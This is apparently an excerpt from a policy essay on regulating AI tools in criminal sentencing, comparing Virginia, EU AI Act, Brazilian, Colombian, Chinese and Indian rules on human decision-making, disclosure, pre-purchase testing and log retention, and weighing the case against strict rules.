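The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, and prohibits any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Its definition of a tool is broad enough to cover both language models and the state's old risk score. The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, and the Supreme Court of Virginia repeats it in its own rules on generative AI.

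Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill in the Virginia General Assembly, wanted to prevent over-reliance on biased and opaque tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The statute does this weakly because it doesn't define "involvement". The bill as introduced described human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving a tool's output, but the final law has no such definition, so a judge who looked at a proposed term for ten seconds and signed it would seem to comply.

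The statute also leaves AI recommendations open to any challenge "permitted by law". This preserves the defendant's existing rights and adds none.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in 2022, saying that AI may not decide cases, that its results are only for reference, and that judges can refuse to use it. But the Shanghai prosecutors' experience suggests that people can find it hard to depart from a number even when they are free to.

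Rules against delegation would not have caught any of the three main kinds of failure. They make a hidden chatbot draft improper but don't help anyone discover it. They also don't stop a judge from reading a proposal with a wrong sentencing factor or a biased recommendation and agreeing with it.

The AI Act requires somewhat more. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them. Since warnings do little against anchoring, a better way to apply the article would be to show judges the system's proposed sentence only after they have written down their own.

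Bans are also easy to break. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained AI errors such as invented quotations. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, although both the office and the intern's law school banned generative AI. A clerk in Wingate's office had also used AI, and that office had no rules on AI. According to The Washington Times (2025), both judges said that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. A citation check would have caught many of these errors, whether a person or a machine had made them. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises them to review all AI-generated content and to be wary of delegating "core judicial functions".

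### Telling the defendant

Colombia's Constitutional Court requires judges to disclose that they used AI, what they used it for and where the results appear in the case. Brazil's resolution lets judges choose whether to mention their use of generative AI in the judgment. The American guidance suggests that judges consider disclosing their use of it.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require a court that uses a high-risk system to tell the people affected that it is using one. For law enforcement uses, the article refers instead to a directive on police data, which lets countries restrict what they tell a suspect. The Commission's draft treats criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for some parts of the Act, so a government might argue that the directive's weaker rule applies to sentencing.

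Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The amendments did not change its starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so a defendant who asked for an explanation now would probably face the objection that no court tool is legally high-risk yet. A court could also reply that the judge did not decide "on the basis of" the output.

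Disclosure rules reveal a hidden draft only if the judge is honest, and the Esquel judge broke such a rule. A notice that "the court used AI" would not have exposed the false conviction in the 48-month example, and none of the rules in the table clearly requires more than such a notice before sentencing.

A biased recommendation is even harder for a single defendant to recognise. If a model adds four months to the sentences it proposes for women, each woman sees only her own proposed sentence and can't compare it with those proposed for men.

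### Testing before a court buys

Testing on many cases is the best protection against that kind of bias. The AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems, examine their training data for bias and state how accurate they are. Developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this if other data would not be enough. However, they assess their own judicial tools without an outside examiner, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy. A developer could report scores from the usual benchmarks, which leave out raw case files and innocent defendants.

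Brazil's resolution requires an impact assessment for high-risk tools. It also bans some tools, including those that predict reoffending from personality or behaviour as grounds for a court's decision. The ban would probably cover COMPAS if a court used it as Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*.

Even good tests help defendants only if someone outside the company learns the results. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that trade secrecy often keeps defendants from examining the software used against them. She doubts that governments will fix this and proposes other methods, including codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators have become less reluctant to regulate since she wrote, but whistleblowers could still matter a great deal because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that a system failed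 a bias test.

Buyers can also ask for the results. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published a framework in March 2026 that guides agencies step by step through buying and using AI. In September it applied the framework to three hypothetical uses: police reports drafted from body-camera audio, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify prisoners. None of the three involves sentencing, and the framework is voluntary.

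Its questions are still useful for a court, including who will use the tool, what data goes into it, whom it affects and whether the agency has enough capacity to oversee it. The last question is easy to neglect. If a court buys a pipeline because its judges are overloaded, those judges probably don't have time to compare the extracted facts with the file.

Testing reduces how often a pipeline gets a sentencing factor wrong, but it can't find the error in a particular defendant's case. It also doesn't help when someone uses a chatbot that the court never bought.

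### Keeping records

Brazil's resolution deals with undisclosed AI drafts better than most court rules do. Judges needn't say in a judgment that they used generative AI, but the court's internal system must record it automatically for monitoring and possible audit. The record doesn't depend on the judge's memory or honesty, unless the judge uses AI on a private phone. Kerala's policy, which covers the state's lower courts, requires an audit record and lets judges use only approved tools.

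The AI Act will require courts to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many appeals. In the Esquel case, for example, the province's highest court ruled nine months after the trial judgment. A period suited to the system's purpose should mean at least until the last appeal is over, but it would be safer to state this explicitly.

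Short retention also makes bias harder to find. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting a two-month difference takes about 140 cases in each of two groups. A court that sentences 20 comparable defendants a month, split equally between the groups, would need

280 / 20 = 14 months

of records, and probably more, because real cases vary more than repeated runs of one case. Pooling records from several courts would shorten the wait.

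If the court has to hand over a stored log, the defence can use it to find a wrong sentencing factor on appeal, though the log doesn't prevent the error. Brazil's records are for internal monitoring and audit, so the defendant may not have access to them.

### The case against strict rules

Delay harms defendants too. Someone held in jail before trial may wait longer than the eventual sentence, and every extra notice, test and hearing takes up scarce court time. This is a serious objection to regulating every program in the same way. It is a weaker objection to the European rules, because the better evidence of time savings in Chinese courts concerns automatic transcription, which the Commission's draft leaves outside the high-risk class. A program that proposes prison terms would also save time, but it would do so by shortening the part of the work where mistakes do the most harm.

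Critics can also say that the rules hold machines to a standard no judge has to meet. Nobody audits judges for bias before they start sentencing, although their sentences vary too. Since 2019, France has made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or compare how they decide. According to an article in the ABA's *Criminal Justice* (2026), a magazine for American lawyers, AI's consistency is promising where people are prone to error or bias, but the technology can bring in biases of its own. Defendants are worse off if strict rules keep out a tool that is fairer than the judges.

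That is a good reason to compare a tool with judges instead of with perfection, but courts should still test it. Nobody has yet shown that a language-model pipeline reduces disparity in real sentences, and a court can't know whether a particular pipeline would without measuring it. Courts could reasonably apply lighter rules to a tool that has outperformed their own judges in a fair test.

Strict rules may also lead some judges to hide their use of AI if disclosing it invites an appeal. Courts can reduce this temptation by offering an approved tool that keeps its own records and by treating disclosure as routine.

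Poorly represented defendants may gain the most from AI. An overworked public defender could use it to find a local rule like the Hunan notice, or a mitigating factor that is easy to miss in the file. Rules on judges' tools needn't prevent this. The Commission's draft excludes software used by the parties and their lawyers from the judicial class.

Disclosure helps defendants without lawyers the least, because they may not know what to do with a notice that the court used a sentencing pipeline. A wealthy defendant can hire an expert to rerun it. Testing the pipeline before courts use it protects both defendants, since neither has to ask for the testing.
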